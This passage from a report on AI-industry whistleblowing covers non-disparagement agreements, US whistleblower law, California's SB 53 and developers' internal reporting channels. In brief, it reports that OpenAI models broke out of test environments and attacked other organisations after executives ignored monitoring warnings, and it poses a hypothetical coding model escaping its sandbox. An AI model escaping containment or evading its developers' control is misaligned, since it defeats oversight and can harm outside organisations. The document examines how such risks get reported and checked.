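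Former employees did not all receive the same message. In one version, OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because an intention can change. Another version released the recipient from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. That person concluded that they could not say publicly that they had been released, and had to write to the company's HR department for permission. The commenter at METR also noticed that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, while the release had come by email.

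*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted over 500 people who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement with the company. When the post was written, five of them had publicly reported being released from it. Some of the 500 had taken senior positions at government AI institutes and at organisations that evaluate AI models. The post therefore invited anyone free of the agreement to say so. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices some internet companies post to state that they have received no secret government order and take down if they receive one. If some people announce that OpenAI has released them, others can begin to wonder whether those who stay silent are still bound.

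Nobody knows how much criticism the agreements prevented. The secrecy clause made outsiders overrate the silence of former staff in the way the earlier calculation describes, since they did not know that a contract might explain it. On the other hand, the commenter at METR had signed and could not remember ever worrying about the financial penalties. This person had assumed that the clause did not reach reasonable, factual criticism, and considered three other pressures stronger:

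- confidentiality agreements;
- the informal ways in which a company can punish people, such as losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues;
- a wish to be seen as a neutral expert and not as a campaigner.

If that is typical, dropping the non-disparagement clause removed the most offensive restriction and perhaps not the most effective one.

A non-disparagement agreement is easier to defend when the company pays for it with something the employee has not yet earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 shortly before his first equity vested, said that the company offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. He would have received something new in exchange for his silence, whereas OpenAI offered Kokotajlo only what he already owned. Such agreements may still be bad for the public, because companies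 may make the largest offers to the people with the most to say.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a July 1 letter to the SEC's chair on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, who had recently filed a formal complaint. According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, they alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement.

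These charges were legally more serious than those in the Vox story, because a company may have some room to restrict public criticism by its staff but has very little to stop them from reporting to a regulator. Transformer's 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 (Grassley 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. Five other senators had written in July.

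AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint. The agency does not normally announce when it opens or closes an investigation into a company, so it may have investigated and found nothing, settled the matter informally, or never begun. The visible results came from OpenAI, which published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and from legislators who drafted new protections for AI workers.

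### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024, after people on LessWrong drew attention to them, its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on June 1. He wrote that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

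McCandlish added that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. That is a real difference from OpenAI, because someone who turns down severance normally gives up only extra pay and keeps what she has already earned. But he also described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them, and a former employee replied that his had clearly barred him from revealing that it existed. Anthropic later released him from the whole agreement. Both clauses are common in the severance templates that American law firms give to start-ups, so Anthropic may well have adopted them without much thought. It does not seem to have told the public about them until outsiders asked.

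Meta enforced the non-disparagement clause in Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement after she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir, in March 2025. Wynn-Williams had been Facebook's director of global public policy. Meta also relied on a term that sent disputes to arbitration, and within days of publication an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. He did not decide whether the book's claims were true, since a non-disparagement clause applies to true and false criticism alike.

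The publisher had not signed the agreement and went on selling the book, which became a bestseller. Wynn-Williams could not discuss it. Transformer describes an appearance in London in late 2025 at which she sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Her case did not concern AI safety, and most critics will never write a book that a company wants to stop. But an engineer with the same two clauses in her contract could face the same order over a blog post, and she would have no publisher to keep distributing it.

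### What US law already voids or limits

Several US laws override parts of these contracts. Most of these laws protect employees who report to the government, but give much less protection to those who speak publicly.

#### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company breaks the rule just by imposing the restriction, and the SEC does not have to show that it silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements in which departing staff gave up their right to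 a whistleblower award.

The rule would cover an engineer who told the SEC that her company had misled investors about its safety tests, but it does not cover a public post about a safety case.

#### Trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a lawsuit filed under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that omits it cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

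The immunity does not cover public posts, though an engineer who discusses only what a safety case already reveals does not need it. It also offers little protection to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, even if she reports it to an official in confidence. Because the Act refers to trade-secret law, an employer might still try to sue her for breach of contract.

#### Collective speech about working conditions

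Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It is the federal law most likely to protect a public statement, and it can override an employer's rule that employees get approval before speaking publicly. In 2017 a Maine hospital dismissed Karen-Jo Young, an activities coordinator, after she wrote to a local newspaper in support of nurses who were worried about staffing. The hospital's media policy barred employees from contacting the press without involving its communications department. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled the dismissal and the policy unlawful, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021.

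A post about a safety case would often fall outside section 7, because the employee has to be acting with colleagues or on their behalf, and the subject has to be connected with their interests as employees. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes and did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. An engineer who tells the public that her company's model is poorly tested seems to be in a similar position. She would have a better claim if she and several colleagues wrote that impossible deadlines were forcing them to work nights and cut the tests short.

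The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. The courts have also excluded managers who shape company policy. Many of the people who know most about a safety case lead teams, so they may have no protection.

The Board applied section 7 to exit agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 employees it was laying off, on condition that they neither disparage it nor disclose the terms. The Board ruled that merely offering such a broad agreement was illegal, because employees who signed it would give up their rights under the Act. Section 7 protects their right to speak about working conditions, so even a generous reading of it would leave much criticism of AI models unprotected.

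The ruling is also vulnerable. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result in the hospital's case but declined to endorse the Board's wider change to its earlier rules. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, withdrew guidance that had told employers to apply the decision broadly. The Board's majority tends to change with the presidency, and a new majority can overturn old decisions, so an employee would be unwise to rely on the broad reading.

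#### California's limits on gag clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) notes that a non-disparagement clause in California cannot stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work. The statute, which California widened in 2022, also protects disclosures about any other unlawful act in the workplace, whether employees make them publicly or to the authorities. Another provision forbids employers to require silence about working conditions, though it does not allow employees to reveal trade secrets.

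Neither provision covers the ordinary case, in which an engineer thinks a lawful safety test was inadequate. She may have a stronger argument if she has reason to believe the company is lying in its safety case, because California's 2025 law on frontier AI prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It is less certain whether a false document counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace".

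### What developers' current rules allow

OpenAI now has the most detailed public policy. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including Congress, without telling the company first. This addresses the main charge in the SEC complaint. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. In the post introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason.

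The policy neither permits nor forbids a post about a published document. It mentions public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law sometimes protects such disclosure, for example after a regulator has failed to act. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who exercise their rights under the policy, but the engineer could not safely rely on that promise because a critical post is not one of the routes the policy describes.

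Staff may have more freedom in practice. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the 2024 open letter put a useful understanding at risk. He wrote that people who worried about AI had always been free to say so in public, and that company leaders had supported this as long as nobody shared confidential information. thezvi, whose newsletter quoted him, doubted that sharing confidential information was the only red line. Employees also learn the limits of an unwritten rule by breaking it.

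Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 8, 2026, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause must exempt safety concerns and allow people to disclose that the clause exists. This would protect the engineer's post from a claim of disparagement. The commitment does not cover confidentiality agreements or prior approval, and Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's agreement. People could also disagree over what counts as a safety concern. The policy presumably would not protect a former employee who accused the company of misleading its customers about prices.

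Other developers disclose less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they have publicly stated that their agreements do not restrict whistleblowing about safety. According to AIWI, in January 2026 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. A zero means that the company had made no such statement, so its contracts may be less restrictive than the score suggests. AIWI also reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their whistleblowing policies by mid-2026. A job candidate at one of these companies would have to ask for the exit papers in advance to learn what she could say after leaving.

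## Reporting channels inside the developers

Employees who find a problem usually tell their employer first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, according to which three quarters of the whistleblowers who received an award had first raised the matter inside their company. An internal reporting channel is any route an employer sets up for raising concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance team or a board committee. Of the six developers that AIWI tracks, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough for an outsider to see how a concern would be handled.

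### OpenAI's two tracks

Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 12, 2026, a report follows one of two tracks. One is for "Misconduct", which means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. The other is for an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks. The engineer in the earlier example could report that the hacking exercises stopped after two hours, even though this breaks no law.

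OpenAI would like an employee with a concern to talk to colleagues first, because judging it takes a lot of background knowledge. It also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a proper debate. If they did, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible up to a point, since a company can't reopen every decision that somebody disagrees with, but safety disputes are often about whether the reasons were sound.

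She can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. If she reports anonymously, OpenAI promises that it cannot use technical data to identify her, and Compliance can ask her questions through the hotline. This promise protects her less when few people know what she is reporting. If only four people knew when the exercises stopped, the company could narrow the source to those four.

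Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise it can escalate the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises them, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

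Compliance therefore doesn't have to decide whether two hours was long enough. If the head of testing knew about the limit and accepted it, the review could stop there. Compliance will tell the engineer when it has finished, but the policy sets no deadline, offers no appeal, and doesn't guarantee that any director will hear of her concern. However, California law now requires regular updates to employees and directors about some reports of catastrophic risk.

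OpenAI has a more definite procedure for misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigation team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who complained gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, the company may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them. Serious allegations may go to the board's Audit Committee.

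The track a report takes can therefore matter a lot. OpenAI lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who notices a skipped test will often not know whether someone skipped it on purpose. She would probably get a faster answer by alleging that they did, which gives her an incentive to make the accusation even though OpenAI wants its staff to raise concerns constructively.

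#### Conflicting duties

Staff can also take a misconduct complaint to the Legal department, but company lawyers represent the company, not the employee. If the employee later sues over retaliation, the same department may help prepare the defence. OpenAI's security investigators also receive complaints and look into some of them. Because the policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct, the same investigators may have to search for leakers. The check for conflicts of interest applies to misconduct reports, and OpenAI describes no similar check for safety concerns.

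Taking documents out of OpenAI's computer systems is also misconduct "unless protected by law". An employee who expects a dispute would want to keep copies of her emails, since she will lose access to them the day the company dismisses her. She would have to work out whether the law protects her, or pay a lawyer to do it.

OpenAI's fairly broad definition of retaliation covers demotion, dismissal and quieter punishments, such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception is hard to avoid, because reporting a concern should not make someone immune to a bad review. But few managers will admit that a bad review is a punishment, so disputes will usually be about whether the feedback was honest, and the company is the first to judge that.

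OpenAI's policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees. It asks contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. It protects former employees only through an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic has published a policy for complaints that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that other complaints, including most complaints about lawbreaking, fall under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

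Anthropic revised the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on March 24. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. This should help people who suspect a problem but don't know the rules well. An employee can ask whether the rules require longer tests without accusing a colleague of anything or setting off the investigation that follows a formal report.

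Employees can file a formal report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that runs hotlines. One Anthropic employee tried an earlier version of the process and described it in an online discussion. The link to the reporting site was public, so he could have used a home computer or filed a report after leaving the company. The site would have given him a random password so he could log in later and read any replies.

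When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to giving staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

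The choice of recipient matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or release models and decides how to interpret the policy. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules may well be complaining about something the officer approved. Sending the report to a director is better, though the commitment does not require the director to be independent of management.

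Anthropic promises to promptly investigate reports of possible noncompliance, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that management rejected. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

The quarterly update is the clearest advantage over OpenAI's written policy, under which Compliance can close a safety concern without any director learning of it. Its value depends on what the updates contain. An update that read "Four reports, none substantiated" would satisfy the commitment as worded, but the directors would learn almost nothing from it. Anthropic also commits to prompt investigation, but it sets no deadline and describes no appeal.

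#### What counts as a breach

Suppose the engineer works at Anthropic and objects to the two-hour limit. Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports that explain its tests and reasoning, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Once they have approved a weak test, she may have trouble calling its use noncompliance with the policy.

Precise rules are easier to enforce. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run certain tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. An employee could have detected the missed deadline just by checking the date. That same year, the company replaced some specific testing requirements with more general ones, such as matching the effort it would expect from an adversary, because the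 science of testing models changes quickly and detailed rules can become outdated. The change left employees with fewer definite promises to hold the company to. They also have to keep up with revisions, because five new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between February and July 2026.

The engineer could also use two channels listed in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a summary of its safety commitments: an internal forum for general concerns and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its products. She may do better by commenting on a draft Risk Report. Anthropic has committed to asking its staff for feedback on weaknesses in the report's method and gaps in its evidence. This feedback goes to the two executives who approve the report, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can elect directors. At least 200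 employees see the final report without redactions.

An engineer can therefore bring a technical objection to the directors without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. This probably suits most disagreements about safety better than a hotline does. But Anthropic does not promise to answer each comment or to publish any of them.

The Responsible Scaling Policy names no regulator or other outside body to which employees can report noncompliance. Employees can report lawbreaking to the government, but breaking a voluntary policy may be legal. An employee whose report fails at every internal stage could then have no option but to go public, and her confidentiality agreement would limit what she could say.

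### How much the developers disclose

AIWI sorts developers into three levels of transparency. A company at Level 0 states that it has a whistleblowing policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact address. At Level 1 it publishes the policy itself, including who investigates, how long they have and how to appeal. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, how satisfied whistleblowers were with the outcome, and what share of them later left the company.

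OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without such pressure, though only in part. No developer has reached Level 2. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well it follows its reporting policy, and it once gave METR some information about how much its staff used the system. Anthropic would reach Level 2 if it published such information regularly.

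The levels measure openness, not quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show constant retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's scores depend on what companies say about their agreements, so Google could score 7 out of 10 without publishing its policy.

Neither organisation seems to rate Microsoft. Microsoft's public code of conduct forbids retaliation and lets staff report concerns anonymously, and its 2025 framework for its most advanced models directs employees with concerns about AI to the same channels.

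| Developer | What it has published | Who receives a safety concern | Time limit | AIWI level | Future of Life Institute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Managers and colleagues, then Compliance or the hotline it runs | None for safety concerns; an update within 30 days for misconduct | 1 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | "Promptly" | 1, in part | 10 |
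| Google DeepMind | Fragments at most | No full procedure published | No full procedure published | 0 | 7 (Google) |
| Meta | Fragments at most | No full procedure published | No full procedure published | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Fragments at most | No full procedure published | No full procedure published | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | General code of conduct | Company-wide reporting channels | No specific limit for AI concerns | Not rated | Not rated |

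Publishing outcomes is not unusual outside AI. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's system among the bottom three. That evaluation covered Google as a whole, and Google DeepMind's own arrangements may be better or worse.

A whistleblowing policy contains few secrets that a competitor could use, so companies probably lose little by publishing one. Publishing outcome figures is riskier. A company with a small safety team might reveal who complained by reporting a single case, and a developer that published an honest count of 50 complaints would look worse than a rival that published nothing. Companies could make complainants harder to identify by grouping cases, but the unfavorable comparison would remain until several companies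 published their figures together.

### Whether employees trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI developers. It reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system, and that some suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. AIWI does not give its sample size or explain how it found its interviewees. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common these fears are.

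They do show what people fear. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider believed that managers would automatically find out if someone took the company's training on how to report a concern. If so, an employee could attract attention just by learning how the channel works. A company can easily avoid this by publishing the policy, which staff can then read at home.

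The fear of retaliation seems reasonable. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, therefore urges great caution about using company channels.

The 95% needs comparing with the share of all whistleblowers who report internally first. Nobody knows that share exactly, but the 75% figure for people who received awards gives a rough idea. If it held for everyone, the people who went to their employer first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC:

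(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

This is only an illustration, because award winners are an unusual group. Some people may also have gone to the SEC because their employer punished them for an internal report, which would inflate the ratio. But the direction makes sense, since a company cannot easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### Whether more reports help

The largest study of internal reporting, quoted by AIWI, found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to welcome complaints. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study, published in 2020 and associated with George Washington University, covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. They got their data from NAVEX, the company that runs Anthropic's hotline.

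The effects were moderate. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article based on an earlier stage of the research, Stubben and Welch compared firms whose use of their reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average firm and one that uses its system more than five in six firms do. The heavier user had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

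Firms with more internal reports may face fewer lawsuits because they catch problems early. They may also have decent managers, which would lead staff to trust the firm with more reports and would mean fewer broken laws. In that case, the hotline might contribute nothing. Researchers can compare firms of similar size in the same industry, but managers' decency is much harder to measure. A useful hotline could also look worse than it is, because a firm with more wrongdoing has more to report. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, such as a law that forced some firms to improve their channels and left similar firms alone.

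The study also compared firms that used hotlines often with firms that used them rarely, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of having a hotline at all. Most reports to corporate hotlines are about ordinary workplace matters such as harassment. Fewer fines are good for the company but not necessarily for the public, because a firm that learns of a problem first may fix it or may just prepare a better defense.

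AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered over 80% of the losses through their whistleblowing channels. This evidence is weaker because EQS sells whistleblowing software and the companies were presumably estimating their own losses.

These findings make it plausible that a well-used reporting channel at an AI developer catches some ordinary misconduct, but they provide little evidence about what happens when an engineer believes a lawful and profitable project is too dangerous.

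### Warnings that reached OpenAI's leaders

Two OpenAI employees came closer to that situation when they emailed top executives a warning about poor monitoring. The executives replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. The New York Times, which revealed the emails, reported that, according to the two employees, the company took no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations.

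A better hotline would not have helped, because the messages had already reached people with the authority to act on them, and those people had replied. It isn't clear that the Raising Concerns Policy would have helped either. If the employees had gone on to Compliance, its reviewers would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. Top executives had just read the warning and decided against it, so the reviewers could easily have answered yes.

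Escalating to the board's Safety and Security Committee might have done more, because directors care less about a particular release date. Under the policy, however, Compliance decides whether to escalate.

The case may look worse in hindsight than it did then. Executives at a large developer presumably receive many warnings, and reporters are more likely to hear about the ones that came true. If OpenAI had received 100 equally serious warnings and 99 had proved unfounded, ignoring the hundredth would be easier to understand. But the executives reportedly responded by talking about the schedule. They did not argue that the monitoring was good enough, which a reply to this warning needed to show.

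Yang (杨, 2026) reports OpenAI's response in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, and said that it had slowed some of its AI development. Having dedicated channels does not address the employees' complaint that executives had heard them and done nothing. Slowing development is a more relevant response, though it came after the incident.

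Independent security researchers described a similar experience. They said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri told reporters that the company acts on researchers' findings immediately. Both accounts could be true of different reports, and without published figures on OpenAI's response times, outsiders cannot tell which is typical.

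AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

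One of their complaints was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights.

In August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company spokesperson said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Several former employees said they weren't surprised by the discovery of the device. The arrest does not prove that the earlier warnings were right, because a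 hidden recording device is a different problem from an open code repository.

According to the sources, staff complained for years and their warnings reached the directors, the highest level of any internal channel, but staff still saw too little change. The board may have had good reasons for its choices. However, OpenAI's policy does not require a director who receives a concern to explain the decision to the person who raised it, so employees could not tell whether the board had considered the warning and rejected it or had moved on without considering it. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter about their dismissal to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, the two safety bodies to which Compliance can escalate a concern, and also published it.

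## What the law protects and whom it leaves out

If a company doesn't act on an employee's warning, she can take it to the government, and whistleblower statutes forbid her employer to retaliate for certain disclosures. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has mostly acted after disasters. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting fraud and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and both protect people who report financial wrongdoing. They offer little protection to an engineer who reports a lawful AI model that she thinks is dangerous.

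### The parts of a whistleblower statute

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers employed by companies that sell shares to the public. It was unclear whether the Act also protected employees of those companies' contractors until the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), twelve years after the Act passed, that it did.

Most whistleblower statutes protect only disclosures about violations of law. A few also protect disclosures about serious dangers, which matters more in a new industry such as AI, where fewer rules apply.

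Legal protection can also depend on who receives the disclosure. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so Somers could not use it. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report to managers, but it gives them much less time to file a retaliation complaint.

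Whistleblowers are sometimes wrong, so statutes set a standard of belief. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken employee if someone with her training and information could sensibly have made the same mistake. Under a good-faith standard, she only needs to have been honest.

An employee who suffers retaliation also needs a remedy, such as her old job back, lost pay or damages, and a realistic way to prove why the company punished her. Under many modern statutes, she has to show only that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

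Suppose an engineer employed by an AI developer and a freelance contractor who tests its models both see a new coding model break out of its sandbox during a test. The developer repairs the sandbox, repeats the test without an escape, and publishes a safety case that mentions only the second test. The engineer and the contractor think the repair is superficial and the model is still dangerous. They also know that leaving out the first test broke no law.

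### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The Act's special protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The contractor is not an employee, so these protections don't cover him. The engineer qualifies if safety testing is part of her job. A colleague in sales who came across the test results would not qualify, and an engineer who trains models and leaves the testing to others might not either. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. According to a California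 Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 as a whole is much narrower than SB 1047.

A covered employee can report a violation of the Act's transparency rules. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

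- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time would not meet this definition. The coding model might meet it because it has already escaped once, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause damage on this scale.

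If she has it, she can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the Act orders that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older and more general law, protects employees who report lawbreaking to any government agency. It would protect reports to the emergency office in many cases, but not where the danger is lawful.

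Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. OpenAI's written policy does not promise its staff that a director will hear of a safety concern. The Act gives them that assurance for catastrophic risks, but it does not require the directors to respond.

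The Act also forbids developers to make or enforce any contract or policy that would stop covered employees from making these disclosures, and requires developers to notify them of their rights. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the contributing-factor standard and recover legal fees if she wins.

She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The order may be worth more to her than damages, because an engineer whose shares vest every few months loses money while she is out of the job.

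Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees have used the Act. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, probably adds no protection for employees. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025) described a ban on retaliation in an earlier version, but legislators removed that section before they passed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

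Accounts differ on whether the final law protects employees. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists employee protections in its summary of the amendments that became law in March 2026, but gives no details. MultiState's account is more convincing because it compares the amended law with California's and explains when and why the section on employee protections was removed.

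Bores has a fair point about labour law. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) explains that Section 740 of the New York Labor Law was extremely narrow. The state then rewrote it, and since January 2022 it has protected employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct that they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual freelancers. Employees usually have to try to alert a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include cases of imminent and serious danger.

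If the contractor worked in New York, he could therefore report the failed test to a regulator with some confidence, which he could not do under SB 53. Section 740 also has no 50-victim threshold. But a New York statute will not help most people who work for OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco.

### The European Union

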